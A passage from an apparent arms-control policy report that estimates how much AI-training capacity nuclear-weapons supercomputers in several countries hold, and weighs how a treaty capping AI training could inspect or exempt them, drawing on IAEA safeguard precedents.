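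EXA1 has two parts, one much more useful for AI than the other. The first, which entered service at the end of 2021, contains 12,960 ordinary AMD processors and no graphics chips. CEA's *EXA* gives its speed as 36 petaflops, or 36 million billion 64-bit operations a second. Ordinary processors of that generation are about twice as fast with 32-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones and gain little more from 16-bit ones, so this part is equivalent to roughly 70 H100s. It would need about 15 months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

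The second part uses Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which combine an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. insideHPC's *Eviden Delivers 104 PFLOPS NVIDIA Powered EXA1 HE Supercomputer for CEA* (2024) gives this part's peak speed as 104 petaflops, while the CEA gives 180. At 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second per chip, those figures imply between about 1,600 and 2,700 chips, each roughly equivalent to one H100. This part could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 to 22 days, but 10^26 would take more than three years.

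Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment ordered Vulcan, a machine with ordinary AMD processors and a speed of about 7 petaflops, in 2020. By the same reasoning as for EXA1, that is about 14 H100-equivalents, just below the draft treaty's limit of 16 for an undeclared cluster. Britain may since have installed a faster machine.

Unlike El Capitan, China's fastest publicly ranked machine, LineShine, has no publicly known connection with nuclear weapons. Its published uses are in open science. According to *CerebroSim* (2026), which used it to simulate a brain, LineShine belongs to the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and has 22,680 nodes. Each node has two 304-core processors and no graphics chips.

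LineShine beats El Capitan on the 64-bit benchmark but is much slower at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses. On a version of the test that allows such arithmetic, it scored 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. Zhou and colleagues trained their largest atomic model on 20,480 of LineShine's nodes at 1.2 exaflops, or 24 percent of the 32-bit peak. That model needed 32-bit numbers, so a language model, which can use lower precision, might train faster. These two results suggest that LineShine would take between a day and a half and ten days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A computer without AI chips can therefore far exceed a limit on AI training, which supports covering every type of processor, as the draft treaty does.

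CNIS is better suited to AI. It has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 45,056 in all, almost as many as El Capitan. Each accelerator has a 16-bit peak of 470 trillion operations a second, about half that of an MI300A, so the whole machine is equivalent to about 21,000 H100s. At 35 percent of its peak, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 37 hours. Zhou and colleagues, who describe both systems, name the center that developed LineShine but not the operator or location of CNIS, and they report no weapons work on CNIS.

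China's counterparts to El Capitan are the computers at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads. Most of the evidence about them comes from attempts to keep American technology out of the academy. The US Commerce Department has restricted exports to it since 1997, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2023 that it had bought American-designed chips at least a dozen times since 2020. It is hard to infer the size of the academy's largest machine from these purchases.

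China's weapons designers may also use computers outside the academy. In 2015 the Commerce Department restricted exports to the supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. It stated that two of their machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, were believed to be used in "nuclear explosive activities". It added four more centers in 2021, including the one in Shenzhen that now runs LineShine. The department's stated reason covered seven organizations together and ranged from military modernization to weapons of mass destruction, so the listing is weak evidence about the Shenzhen center's role in nuclear work. It is not evidence about the use of LineShine, which the center installed years later.

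If the American allegation about the Tianhe machines is correct, weapons computers are less clearly separated from other computers in China than at Livermore. A national center could run weapons simulations and weather forecasts on the same computer. An inspector could not then identify the sensitive machines from a list of weapons laboratories, and China could claim that almost any large computer was sensitive.

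Russia has two weapons design institutes, in the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. Much of what the public knows about computing at Sarov comes from a criminal case. In February 2018 the BBC reported that Russian security officers had arrested engineers at the Sarov center for trying to mine cryptocurrency on its supercomputer. The center had switched on a one-petaflop machine in 2011. If that machine used ordinary processors, it would equal about two H100-equivalents, far too little for large-scale training. But the figure is fifteen years old, and the machine has probably been replaced.

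The Sarov engineers were reportedly caught because they connected the computer to the internet, which the center did not allow. A training run would not need a connection once the software and text were in place. The case shows that people inside a weapons laboratory can use its computer for work unrelated to weapons, and that the laboratory's own security officers may catch them. It is less reassuring about a run ordered by the government, because the same officers would be protecting it.

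| Machine | Known weapons role | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | Yes | 44,000 | 18 hours |
| EXA1, accelerated part, France | Yes | 1,600 to 2,700 | 12 to 22 days |
| EXA1, first part, France | Yes | 70 | 15 months |
| Vulcan, Britain | Yes | 14 | 6 to 7 years |
| CNIS, China | None | 21,000 | 37 hours |
| LineShine, China | None | Probably over 8,000 | 1.5 to 10 days |
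| China Academy of Engineering Physics | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sarov and Snezhinsk, Russia | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Apart from LineShine's, the times assume 35 percent of peak.

The public rankings cannot supply the missing numbers for China and Russia. A computer appears on the TOP500 list only if someone runs the test and submits or publishes the result, and a government may decline to do so. China kept its fastest machines off the list for years. Western specialists concluded that it had at least two exascale computers by 2021, but neither was listed. A weapons laboratory has even more reason to stay off the list, so an unlisted laboratory could have a machine of any size, from Vulcan's to El Capitan's.

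Other countries can already estimate El Capitan's capacity without asking the United States. For machines at the Chinese academy and the Russian institutes, the first detailed figures would come from declarations by China and Russia, which outsiders could check only against chip purchases, electricity use and intelligence reports. Parties to an agreement would therefore have to settle how large an unseen machine was before they could address what it was doing, and they might disagree about its size.

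### Are the machines too small to matter?

A government that wanted to keep inspectors out could argue that weapons computers have too little capacity to matter. El Capitan has about 0.3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A state that wanted to build a frontier model in secret would need to run many experiments as well as the final training run, and a serious project would occupy its best weapons computer for a year or more. It would give up its means of certifying its warheads in exchange for a model that companies could have trained much faster before the agreement.

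The argument is fairly convincing for a secret attempt to overtake the late-2026 frontier, but much weaker for a violation of the draft treaty, whose ban starts at 10^24 FLOP. One percent of El Capitan's chips, about 445, could reach that threshold in 76 days. The laboratory would lose about 30 of its 3,000 standard problems a day, so the damage to weapons work would hardly deter anyone. An inspector watching the building's total power use would be unlikely to notice such a small change.

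Once an agreement took effect, the world's total stock of chips would also be a less useful comparison, because inspectors would be monitoring the commercial clusters or their owners would have switched them off. A cheat would look for unmonitored computers, and the draft permits no unmonitored cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. El Capitan is about 2,800 times that size and, if it were exempt, could be the largest unmonitored AI computer in the world.

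Better training methods would let the same hardware train more capable models each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency gains cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. After three years, El Capitan could train it in about eight hours instead of 76 days, and the run would fall below the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues use a slower estimate of threefold a year, which would bring the run below the threshold in a little over four years.

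An agreement might slow this progress. The draft would stop the large experiments that companies use to make many of these gains, and it would also restrict research into training methods. But governments would find limits on research harder to verify than limits on chips, because a small group can develop an idea on modest hardware. A weapons machine that seemed harmless when the agreement began could therefore become a serious concern even if no chips were added.

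A state could also combine several machines. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a language model across Frontier and two European supercomputers, Snellius in the Netherlands and LUMI in Finland, with different chips and software. Some of the difficulties came from ordinary operating rules. Frontier, for example, cut off long-lived connections to the outside world and limited jobs to 24 hours. A government that owned all the machines could change such rules.

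Sites could train a model together without exceptionally fast links. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a line carrying 100 gigabits a second could send it in 16 seconds. If each site trained on its own and exchanged results once an hour, the transfers would take less than 1 percent of the time, although training works less well if the exchanges are too rare. Los Alamos and Sandia already use El Capitan from a distance, so some secure connection exists between American weapons sites. Inspectors would have to consider what the sites could do together, even if they had cleared each one as too small.

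The claim that weapons machines are too small is true of some of them. Vulcan and the first part of EXA1 would take a year or more to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a state would have easier ways to cheat. But the claim is true only until the next upgrade, because supercomputer makers increasingly use the kind of chip that also trains AI. The second part of EXA1 has three to five times the 64-bit speed of the first, but more than twenty times its capacity for AI training.

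## AI work already done on classified machines

The United States could not truthfully give an inspector the simplest assurance, that nobody does AI work on its weapons computers. In August 2025, Los Alamos announced that Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, was running one of OpenAI's most advanced models. An inspector would have to confirm a narrower claim, and the best one depends on what the laboratories use AI for.

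Running a model means giving it inputs while its parameters stay fixed. Adapting a model means training a finished model further on new data, which changes its parameters. Training from scratch starts with random parameters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits both adapting and training from scratch, but lets countries keep running existing models on monitored chips.

### Running a commercial model on Venado

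Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. That is 160 times the draft treaty's threshold for declaring a cluster. At 35 percent of its peak speed, Venado could reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days.

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a partnership to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network, where Livermore and Sandia would share it. According to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the o3 model's parameters to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases that May. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on the classified machine. Vox described the purpose of the move as weapons research.

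These accounts all describe running a finished model, and none mentions training it further. Running a model still makes inspection harder, because it uses the same matrix multiplications as training, though only about a third as many per token. Vox reported that demand for o3 was immediately overwhelming, so Venado's chips may spend long periods on this arithmetic. An inspector could once have treated heavy matrix multiplication on a weapons computer as a warning sign, but on Venado it could come from running o3.

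Scher and colleagues point out that training a model requires much faster links between chips than running one, which gives an inspector one way to tell them apart. Reinforcement learning makes the difference less clear. In this kind of training, a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to favor the better ones. Much of the computing goes into generating the answers, which is the same work as running the model.

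Scientists have also trained small models on Venado from scratch, though apparently before it joined the classified network. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a team built models that predict the forces between atoms, each within 24 hours. At 35 percent of its peak, the whole machine would perform about 8 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. The training must have used far less, because the team also used the machine for the quantum calculations that supplied the training data.

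### Adapting models at the weapons laboratories

The three weapons laboratories have also adapted models together. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes an NNSA-funded pilot project that used federated learning to build one model, Chandler, without exchanging the laboratories' data. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares the new parameters. Software averages the parameters, and the next round of training starts from the average.

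Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, gives enough detail to estimate the scale. The team mostly used Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. In the largest completed test, it trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2 billion tokens of recent scientific papers, going through them twice. By the six-times rule, that took:

6 × 70 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

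The test ran at a single site for 38 hours on 64 MI300A chips, the type in El Capitan, at an average of about 20 percent of their peak performance. This is about a sixth of the amount of computation at which the draft treaty would require approval. The federated version of the same model was unfinished when Carlson presented the work.

Neither account states that the pilot used classified data or classified machines. The team tested its training software on El Capitan, though perhaps before the machine began classified work. But Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA's simulation office, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets".

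In *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable*, Westlund (2026) lists openly downloadable models that staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory can run in the laboratory's classified computing facility. The list also includes hardware and software to "train or fine-tune" models on laboratory data, but does not specify whether staff can use these tools on the classified side. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) planned to combine weapons simulations with large machine-learning tools on its El Capitan supercomputer, and Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) mentioned language models among the machine's expected uses. Neither source describes a completed training run on secret data.

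A laboratory can also build an assistant that uses secret documents without training it on them. Software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Livermore offers this to some projects. This method counts as running a model, so the draft treaty's training limits would not apply. But it works only where the documents are available, and the three laboratories cannot easily share theirs. Carlson gives that as a reason for sharing a trained model instead.

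### Mission, Vision and the classified cloud

Los Alamos plans two larger machines on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Nvidia says Mission will replace the laboratory's Crossroads computer for classified work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says Vision will do unclassified work and have similar AI capabilities. Early announcements gave 2027 as the date for both, but in July 2026 NNSA (2026) expected full deployment "in 2027 and 2028". The best public clue to their size is their price. HPE, which will build them, describes them as part of a $370 million investment, compared with about $600 million for El Capitan.

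Mission will replace Crossroads, which has ordinary Intel processors, and will bring AI chips to work that now runs without them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) expects Mission to support detailed weapon simulations and "frontier-scale AI models" on one platform, which could mean running such models or training them. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a Los Alamos fact sheet, explicitly proposes using the laboratory's data, including data from weapons tests, "to build frontier-class AI models", but presents this as something that sustained investment would make possible. For Vision, NNSA mentions foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks.

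Mission and Vision will each serve several groups of users at once. An inspector might therefore find a warhead simulation and an AI job running on the same machine, and a meter on the building would record only their combined power draw.

Some secret work will also move to a commercial cloud. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service, set up with Amazon Web Services, that can process Secret Restricted Data. It will host the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, a government program that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI. MeriTalk lists digital engineering, simulation and data analysis among the service's uses. These descriptions do not show whether anyone will run, adapt or train AI models on it.

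In an apparently related contract, the NNSA awarded Amazon up to $30.7 million for an "AWS Genesis Demonstrator", covering high-performance computing support and data processing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA explores pilot project with AWS for Genesis, fed spending site says* (2026). That sum is small by the standards of the AI industry, but it doesn't rule out training above the draft treaty's ban threshold. If an H100 cost $10 an hour and all the money went on chips, it would pay for almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP at 35 percent of peak, several times the threshold.

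In June 2026, NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight-test vehicle that its laboratories developed with AI, supercomputing and 3D printing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes the 11-foot vehicle as AI-designed. According to Aerospace Testing International, the laboratories designed and built it in about six months and dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in May. The announcements do not identify the AI models or the computers. The engineers may have run a commercial model, adapted one or trained their own, and an inspector could not tell which from the finished vehicle.

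### Five claims a host might make

A host could make at least five different claims about AI on its weapons computers. The table starts with the most sweeping.

| Claim | Does the US record fit it? | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-capable chips | No | An inventory of the hardware |
| No AI use | No, since August 2025 at the latest | Knowledge of every program on the machine |
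| No training of neural networks | Perhaps today, but not under current plans | Proof that even very small training jobs did not run |
| No training run above a FLOP limit | Yes, for every run with a public estimate | An upper bound on the operations used for training |
| No training of a general-purpose model | Perhaps today, but not under current plans | Knowledge of the training data and what the model can do |

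The claim that a machine has no AI chips would be the easiest to check, because an inspector could identify the hardware without learning anything about the work. Britain could have made this claim for Vulcan, and the United States could make it for Crossroads until Mission replaces it. But a machine without AI chips can still exceed the ban threshold, as LineShine could, so the host would have to claim that the machine was too slow to train a large model, whether or not its chips counted as AI chips.

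A ban on all AI use on these machines would be almost impossible to verify, and no limit on training requires one. Scientists increasingly build small learned models into ordinary simulations, for example to replace a slow calculation with a fast approximation. An inspector would have to examine the weapons codes to rule out all such models.

No public account clearly describes a laboratory training a neural network on a classified machine, so the United States might be able to make the third claim today. It would soon regret the promise, because Hammond has said the NNSA needs to train models on classified data. An inspector also could not check the claim properly, because training runs can be very small. The 70-billion-parameter Llama test used 64 chips, which would be 0.14 percent of El Capitan, and a small physics model could train on one chip in minutes. The draft treaty permits such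 runs without approval, so searching for them would intrude on the laboratory's work for no benefit.

A claim about general-purpose models comes closest to what worries supporters of a limit, but checking it requires the most revealing evidence. Two training runs can use the same program and the same number of operations, even if one uses data from warhead tests and the other uses text from the internet. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look at the data or query the finished model. The term "general-purpose" is also vague. Carlson's team is now reusing its methods to train foundation models for partial differential equations, which describe heat, fluids and shock waves. Such a model would be general within physics but could not hold a conversation.

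The claim about general-purpose models is also separate from the claim about FLOP. A laboratory that spent an afternoon adapting Llama would have trained a general-purpose model while staying far below any FLOP limit. A laboratory could also exceed the limit by training an enormous physics model that isn't general-purpose.

That leaves the FLOP limit as the most useful claim to check. It allows the AI work that the laboratories are known to do, it matches the rule in the draft treaty, and it concerns a quantity, so an inspector does not have to know what a model learned. El Capitan could reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 hours with only 1 percent of its chips, so an inspector enforcing that threshold would need far more detailed evidence than one looking only for runs above 10^24. Instruments that report only a yes or a no might provide some of that evidence.

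### A commercial model trained on weapons data

The FLOP limit is hardest to apply when a laboratory takes a commercial model and trains it further on secret weapons data. The draft treaty treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training" and bans it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. Scher and colleagues set the lower limit because many existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone can download some of them. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they could prevent large changes to them.

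Suppose Los Alamos adapted a 70-billion-parameter model. It would reach the limit after:

10^23 / (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 240 billion tokens

Sandia's first collection of its own data for the Chandler project had about 150 million tokens. The laboratory would have to train a model of this size on that data about 1,600 times to reach 10^23 FLOP, so specialized documents alone are unlikely to bring it near the limit.

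A larger model would reach the limit with less data. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them used for every token, would reach it with about 17 billion tokens, and a single pass through 2 billion tokens would require approval. A laboratory could also train on the output of its simulations, which it can produce in almost any quantity. So a small archive of secret reports would not guarantee that a training run was small.

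Getting approval would be a serious problem even for runs well below the ban. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the host would have to report its training code and data and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model, including the finished version. The draft's notes list classified data among the material staff must protect, so Scher and colleagues evidently foresaw that inspectors might see some.

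Those protections would not be enough for nuclear weapons data. The United States would have to show a Chinese inspector the data from its warhead tests, and sharing it with technical staff from states without nuclear weapons might breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft allows a laboratory to use up to 10^23 FLOP to adapt a model, but a laboratory using weapons data would probably have to stop at 10^22, the most it could use without approval.

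Negotiators could solve this with an exception. The draft lets the technical body authorize exceptions for activities its director considers safe, although either the United States or China could veto them. An exception might let a laboratory adapt models on secret data up to 10^23 FLOP if an inspector could confirm the number of operations without seeing the data. China would presumably want the same exception for its own laboratories.

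The finished model may be as sensitive as its training data, because language models sometimes memorize passages and can repeat them when a user asks the right question. Sandia Lab News reports that the Chandler team is still working to prevent this. US officials would probably treat the parameters of a model trained on weapons data as secret until they had shown that nobody could extract the data. An inspector could then neither take a copy nor test the model freely, because its answers might contain Restricted Data.

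A check on the amount of training needs much less information. The six-times rule uses only the number of parameters and the number of tokens, and neither describes a warhead. For a model that started as Llama, the number of parameters is already public. The host could declare both numbers at little risk, but the inspector would need independent evidence that they were true. A laboratory could cheat by describing a large run on general text as a small run on weapons reports, then citing secrecy as the reason not to show the files.

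The inspector would also have to know which runs to add together. Hammond wants to retrain models consistently, and the draft's definition of a training run does not settle whether a year of monthly updates to one model counts as one run or twelve. Federated learning raises the same question across sites. If three laboratories each contributed 4 × 10^22 FLOP to a shared model, the total would exceed the 10^23 limit even though each contribution was below it.

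### Whether the trend makes an exemption riskier

This record may mean that an exemption for weapons computers becomes more dangerous every year. The previous generation of classified machines at Los Alamos was poorly suited to AI, but Mission is designed for it. The lack of working software is a practical obstacle to cheating, and the laboratories are removing it. Carlson's team has trained models on the same type of chip as El Capitan's, although the team still had frequent timeouts. The Genesis Mission also brings together computers that used to serve separate purposes. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore researcher, told Scientific American that it is a way to focus the laboratories' resources on a single objective.

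An exemption might also be hard to confine to the laboratories. If it covered all computers that process Restricted Data, it would extend to Amazon's classified cloud. MeriTalk reports that Amazon plans to add 1.3 gigawatts of AI computing for government customers, more than 40 times El Capitan's power draw. Much of that will presumably serve ordinary agencies, but outsiders would struggle to tell how much was used for secret nuclear work.

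The opposite reading is that the laboratories are customers of the AI industry and have little reason to compete with it. Their largest training run with a public estimate used about one sixty-thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP typical of a frontier model. When Los Alamos wanted a frontier model, it got one from OpenAI. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said that private investment in AI far outpaces the government's and that the government "can no longer set the pace" (FedScoop, *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, 2026). Congress has set aside $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to develop AI models with industry (CSIS, *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*), which is less than another El Capitan would cost.

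The second reading describes the present better. The record contains one clear case of a frontier model running on a classified machine, some modest adaptation of models, and several ambitions. The adaptation may have been entirely unclassified. The laboratories now leave frontier training to companies, but under a limit on AI training, OpenAI could no longer supply a better model each year. A government that wanted one would have to train it in secret, perhaps on an exempt weapons computer whose staff had already adapted models.

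## Exempting weapons machines under a cap

The simplest way to protect weapons secrets is to keep inspectors away from weapons computers. Governments have negotiated exemptions for other military work, and nuclear-weapon states would probably ask for one in an agreement on AI training. The risk to other parties would depend on how much computing power the exemption covered and whether they could tell if that power grew.

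### Three forms of exemption

Under a full exclusion, the host would declare nothing about a site and admit no inspectors. The other parties would know only what the United States chose to publish about El Capitan, and perhaps nothing about a Chinese or Russian machine.

Under a capped exclusion, the host still admits no inspectors, but it declares the total AI-capable computing power of its exempt machines and promises to keep it below a ceiling. The other parties can't check what the machines are used for, so they rely on the ceiling to limit how much AI training the machines could do.

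Lighter verification keeps the machines under the same rules as any other cluster, but inspectors use less intrusive methods. Article VII, paragraph 5 of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes this approach, with more automated methods and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues concede that this may look unfair, since a commercial data center could have resident inspectors while a weapons laboratory did not. The host would still have to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not verify.

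A government might refuse even to declare its chips. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centers and may be unwilling to let anyone track them. Such a state would accept only a full exclusion.

### National security exclusions in law

The United States already has a full exclusion in its agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to bombs. Many countries have signed an Additional Protocol that gives the agency more information and access. According to NRC's *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the US nuclear regulator, the American version is nearly identical to the standard one, but one article exempts activities "of direct national security significance".

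Congress put the exclusion into domestic law in terms that would cover Livermore's weapons work. Under the US Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, no Energy Department or Defense Department site of direct national security significance "shall be declared or be subject to IAEA inspection". A defense procurement rule, *National security exclusion*, notes that the United States can declare exclusions unilaterally. The law also restricts checks from a distance. In the text published by GovInfo, one condition for wide-area environmental sampling is that it must not give the IAEA access to excluded locations or information.

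An AI agreement could copy this wording, but the exclusion would do more damage there, because a limit on AI training would bind the United States itself and an excluded computer could be used to break it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so IAEA inspectors who stay out of Livermore miss no violation of the treaty's ban on acquiring them. Congress noted in *22 USC 8101* that American participation in the protocol is completely voluntary. President Johnson first offered inspections in 1967 to win over industrialized countries that were reluctant to accept them while the nuclear powers did not.

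Other nuclear-weapon states could point to their own precedents. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2017) compares the five states' protocols and finds that Russia's and China's have no provision for access.

The European Union's AI Act also fully exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them (*Article 2*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The Act's *Recital 24* justifies the military part by citing the EU's founding treaty and the special character of defense policy. This argument is mainly about how powers are divided between the EU and its members, so it offers little support for an exemption in a treaty meant to limit governments themselves.

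The word "exclusively" would also be hard to enforce. A weapons computer that trained a general-purpose model for other agencies might lose its exemption, but outsiders couldn't detect this without knowing what the computer was running. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is difficult even to distinguish from public security, which includes ordinary policing.

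### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The closest parallel to a capped exemption is the treatment of nuclear submarines under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty does not forbid countries without nuclear weapons from powering submarines with reactors, but it requires them to place their nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. A navy would not want inspectors examining its reactors, yet some submarine fuel can be used in bombs.

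Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, deals with this conflict. It lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, under conditions that Rockwood sets out:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity and makes clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes.
2. It also promises not to use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are suspended.
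3. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
4. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material and of any exports.
5. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified information about it, but a state needs the agency's agreement to the arrangement before it can exempt material. In 1978 the IAEA's director general said that the agency's staff must report any such arrangement to its Board of Governors, which would decide what action to take.

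The drafters also tried to keep the exemption narrow. They agreed that transport, storage, enrichment and reprocessing are not inherently military, so a state could not withdraw material just because it was enriching it for a submarine. But they left this understanding out of the final text, and it is hard to apply because the IAEA has to decide when fuel becomes military without seeing the classified details that might settle the question.

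Canada encountered this problem in the late 1980s. It planned to send uranium to a nuclear-weapon state, which would enrich it, make it into fuel and return it inside a reactor. Canada considered ending safeguards before the uranium left the country, but the IAEA's staff wanted to end them as late as possible. Canada also considered avoiding paragraph 14 through a direct transfer between militaries. It then dropped its submarine plan, so the dispute produced no arrangement that others could copy.

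Australia and Brazil have since taken up the procedure. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help under the AUKUS partnership. Its partners are to supply the reactors sealed and already fueled, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the program. Its exemption could therefore cover a small number of sealed reactors that inspectors can count.

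Brazil's case is harder because it is developing the submarine, the reactor and the fuel itself, according to its working paper published by the United Nations. It regards propulsion as a peaceful use of nuclear energy, so its safeguards agreement provides for "special procedures" instead of withdrawal from safeguards. Brazil formally opened talks on these procedures in 2022, according to International Business Times. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the first submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, so there is time to settle the procedures.

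Stewart (2022) interviewed officials and got the impression that Brazil would ask to put nearly all of its military fuel cycle under special procedures. Stewart called this an incredibly broad request that would alarm many countries. The request would also conflict with the drafters' view that enrichment is not inherently military. An exemption for weapons computers could expand in the same way.

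Rockwood also warns that careless use of the submarine exemption in paragraph 14 could greatly increase the risk of undetected diversion, and that a state might export withdrawn material to a country where nobody inspects it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2017) adds that new nuclear submarine states would blur the distinction between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

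Much of the procedure would suit an AI agreement. A host could declare the number and type of its exempt chips, as a navy declares the quantity and composition of its fuel. It could exempt them only while they did weapons work, and return them to inspection afterward. The other parties would have to consent to the arrangement but would have no right to see the simulations.

The comparison fails because misusing a chip doesn't change the number of chips. If a state makes a bomb from submarine fuel, the uranium is missing when the IAEA next measures the stock. A chip used for two months to train a forbidden model is still in its rack afterward, and someone can carry the finished model out of the site on a few drives. Counting chips limits how much a state can cheat, but a correct count is no evidence that it hasn't cheated.

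### The case for a cap

Supporters of a capped exemption could argue that the exempt machines are small, that inspectors can count chips without learning secrets, and that outsiders would notice if a state added more chips. If they were right, the parties would accept a known and limited risk in return for an agreement that nuclear-weapon states might sign.

Whether a weapons machine fits under a cap depends on the training limit the cap is meant to enforce. At 35 percent of peak speed, about 92 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a cap meant to prevent a training run of that size could be no higher. Britain's Vulcan and the older part of France's EXA1 would fit under it, but El Capitan is about 480 times too large. A cap high enough to allow El Capitan would therefore also allow a run that violates the draft treaty.

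Other proposals set higher thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one whose ban starts at 10^25 FLOP and two whose bans start at 10^27. El Capitan would need about two years to reach 10^27, so exempting it would be much less dangerous under those two. Both also limit the speed of a cluster, one to 10^19 operations a second and the other to 10^20. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is about 4.4 × 10^19, which exceeds the first limit but not the second.

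El Capitan's share of the world's AI computing, about 0.3 percent, is a poor measure of this risk. A cap would also have to apply to all of a state's exempt machines together, since several sites can train one model. Other nuclear-weapon states would probably demand the same ceiling. If all five nuclear-weapon states built up to El Capitan's size, together they would have about 220,000 H100-equivalents outside inspection. A cap might therefore encourage a country such as Britain to install AI chips it would not otherwise have bought.

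The second claim, that chips can be counted, is stronger. A chip's type and peak speed are usually public and reveal nothing about the weapons code it will run. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory or where a company assembles the computer, before anyone loads secret data. The count would have to include ordinary processors, such as LineShine's, as well as AI chips.

Chips that a state already has are much harder to count, especially at the Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. A false first declaration could therefore hide more computing power than any later purchase.

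The third claim, that growth would be visible, is true of a large new data center and mostly false of a few extra racks.

### Checking a cap from outside

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into several tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared work follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. Under a capped exemption, inspectors give up the first two checks at weapons sites. The exemption's safety therefore depends entirely on the chip count, which inspectors would have to verify without going inside.

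Procurement records are the best starting point because few companies can make advanced chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the factory and compare it with sales records. They could then check at the laboratory's gate that each delivery matched the order.

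These records would miss smuggled chips, chips a state bought before the agreement, and chips from any factory without inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, more than twenty times the number in El Capitan.

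Delivery records also cover only the chips that enter a laboratory. When the laboratory replaces a machine, it must remove or disable the old chips, or the total will rise above the cap. It might be unwilling to hand over chips that had processed Restricted Data, in which case it would have to destroy them in front of inspectors or prove in some other way that they were gone.

Electricity use and cooling give a rough independent check, since almost all the power that chips use becomes heat. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of the signs detectable from outside with the time each amount of capacity, running at 35 percent of peak, would take to reach the level the draft treaty bans.

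| Hidden capacity, H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 3 days |
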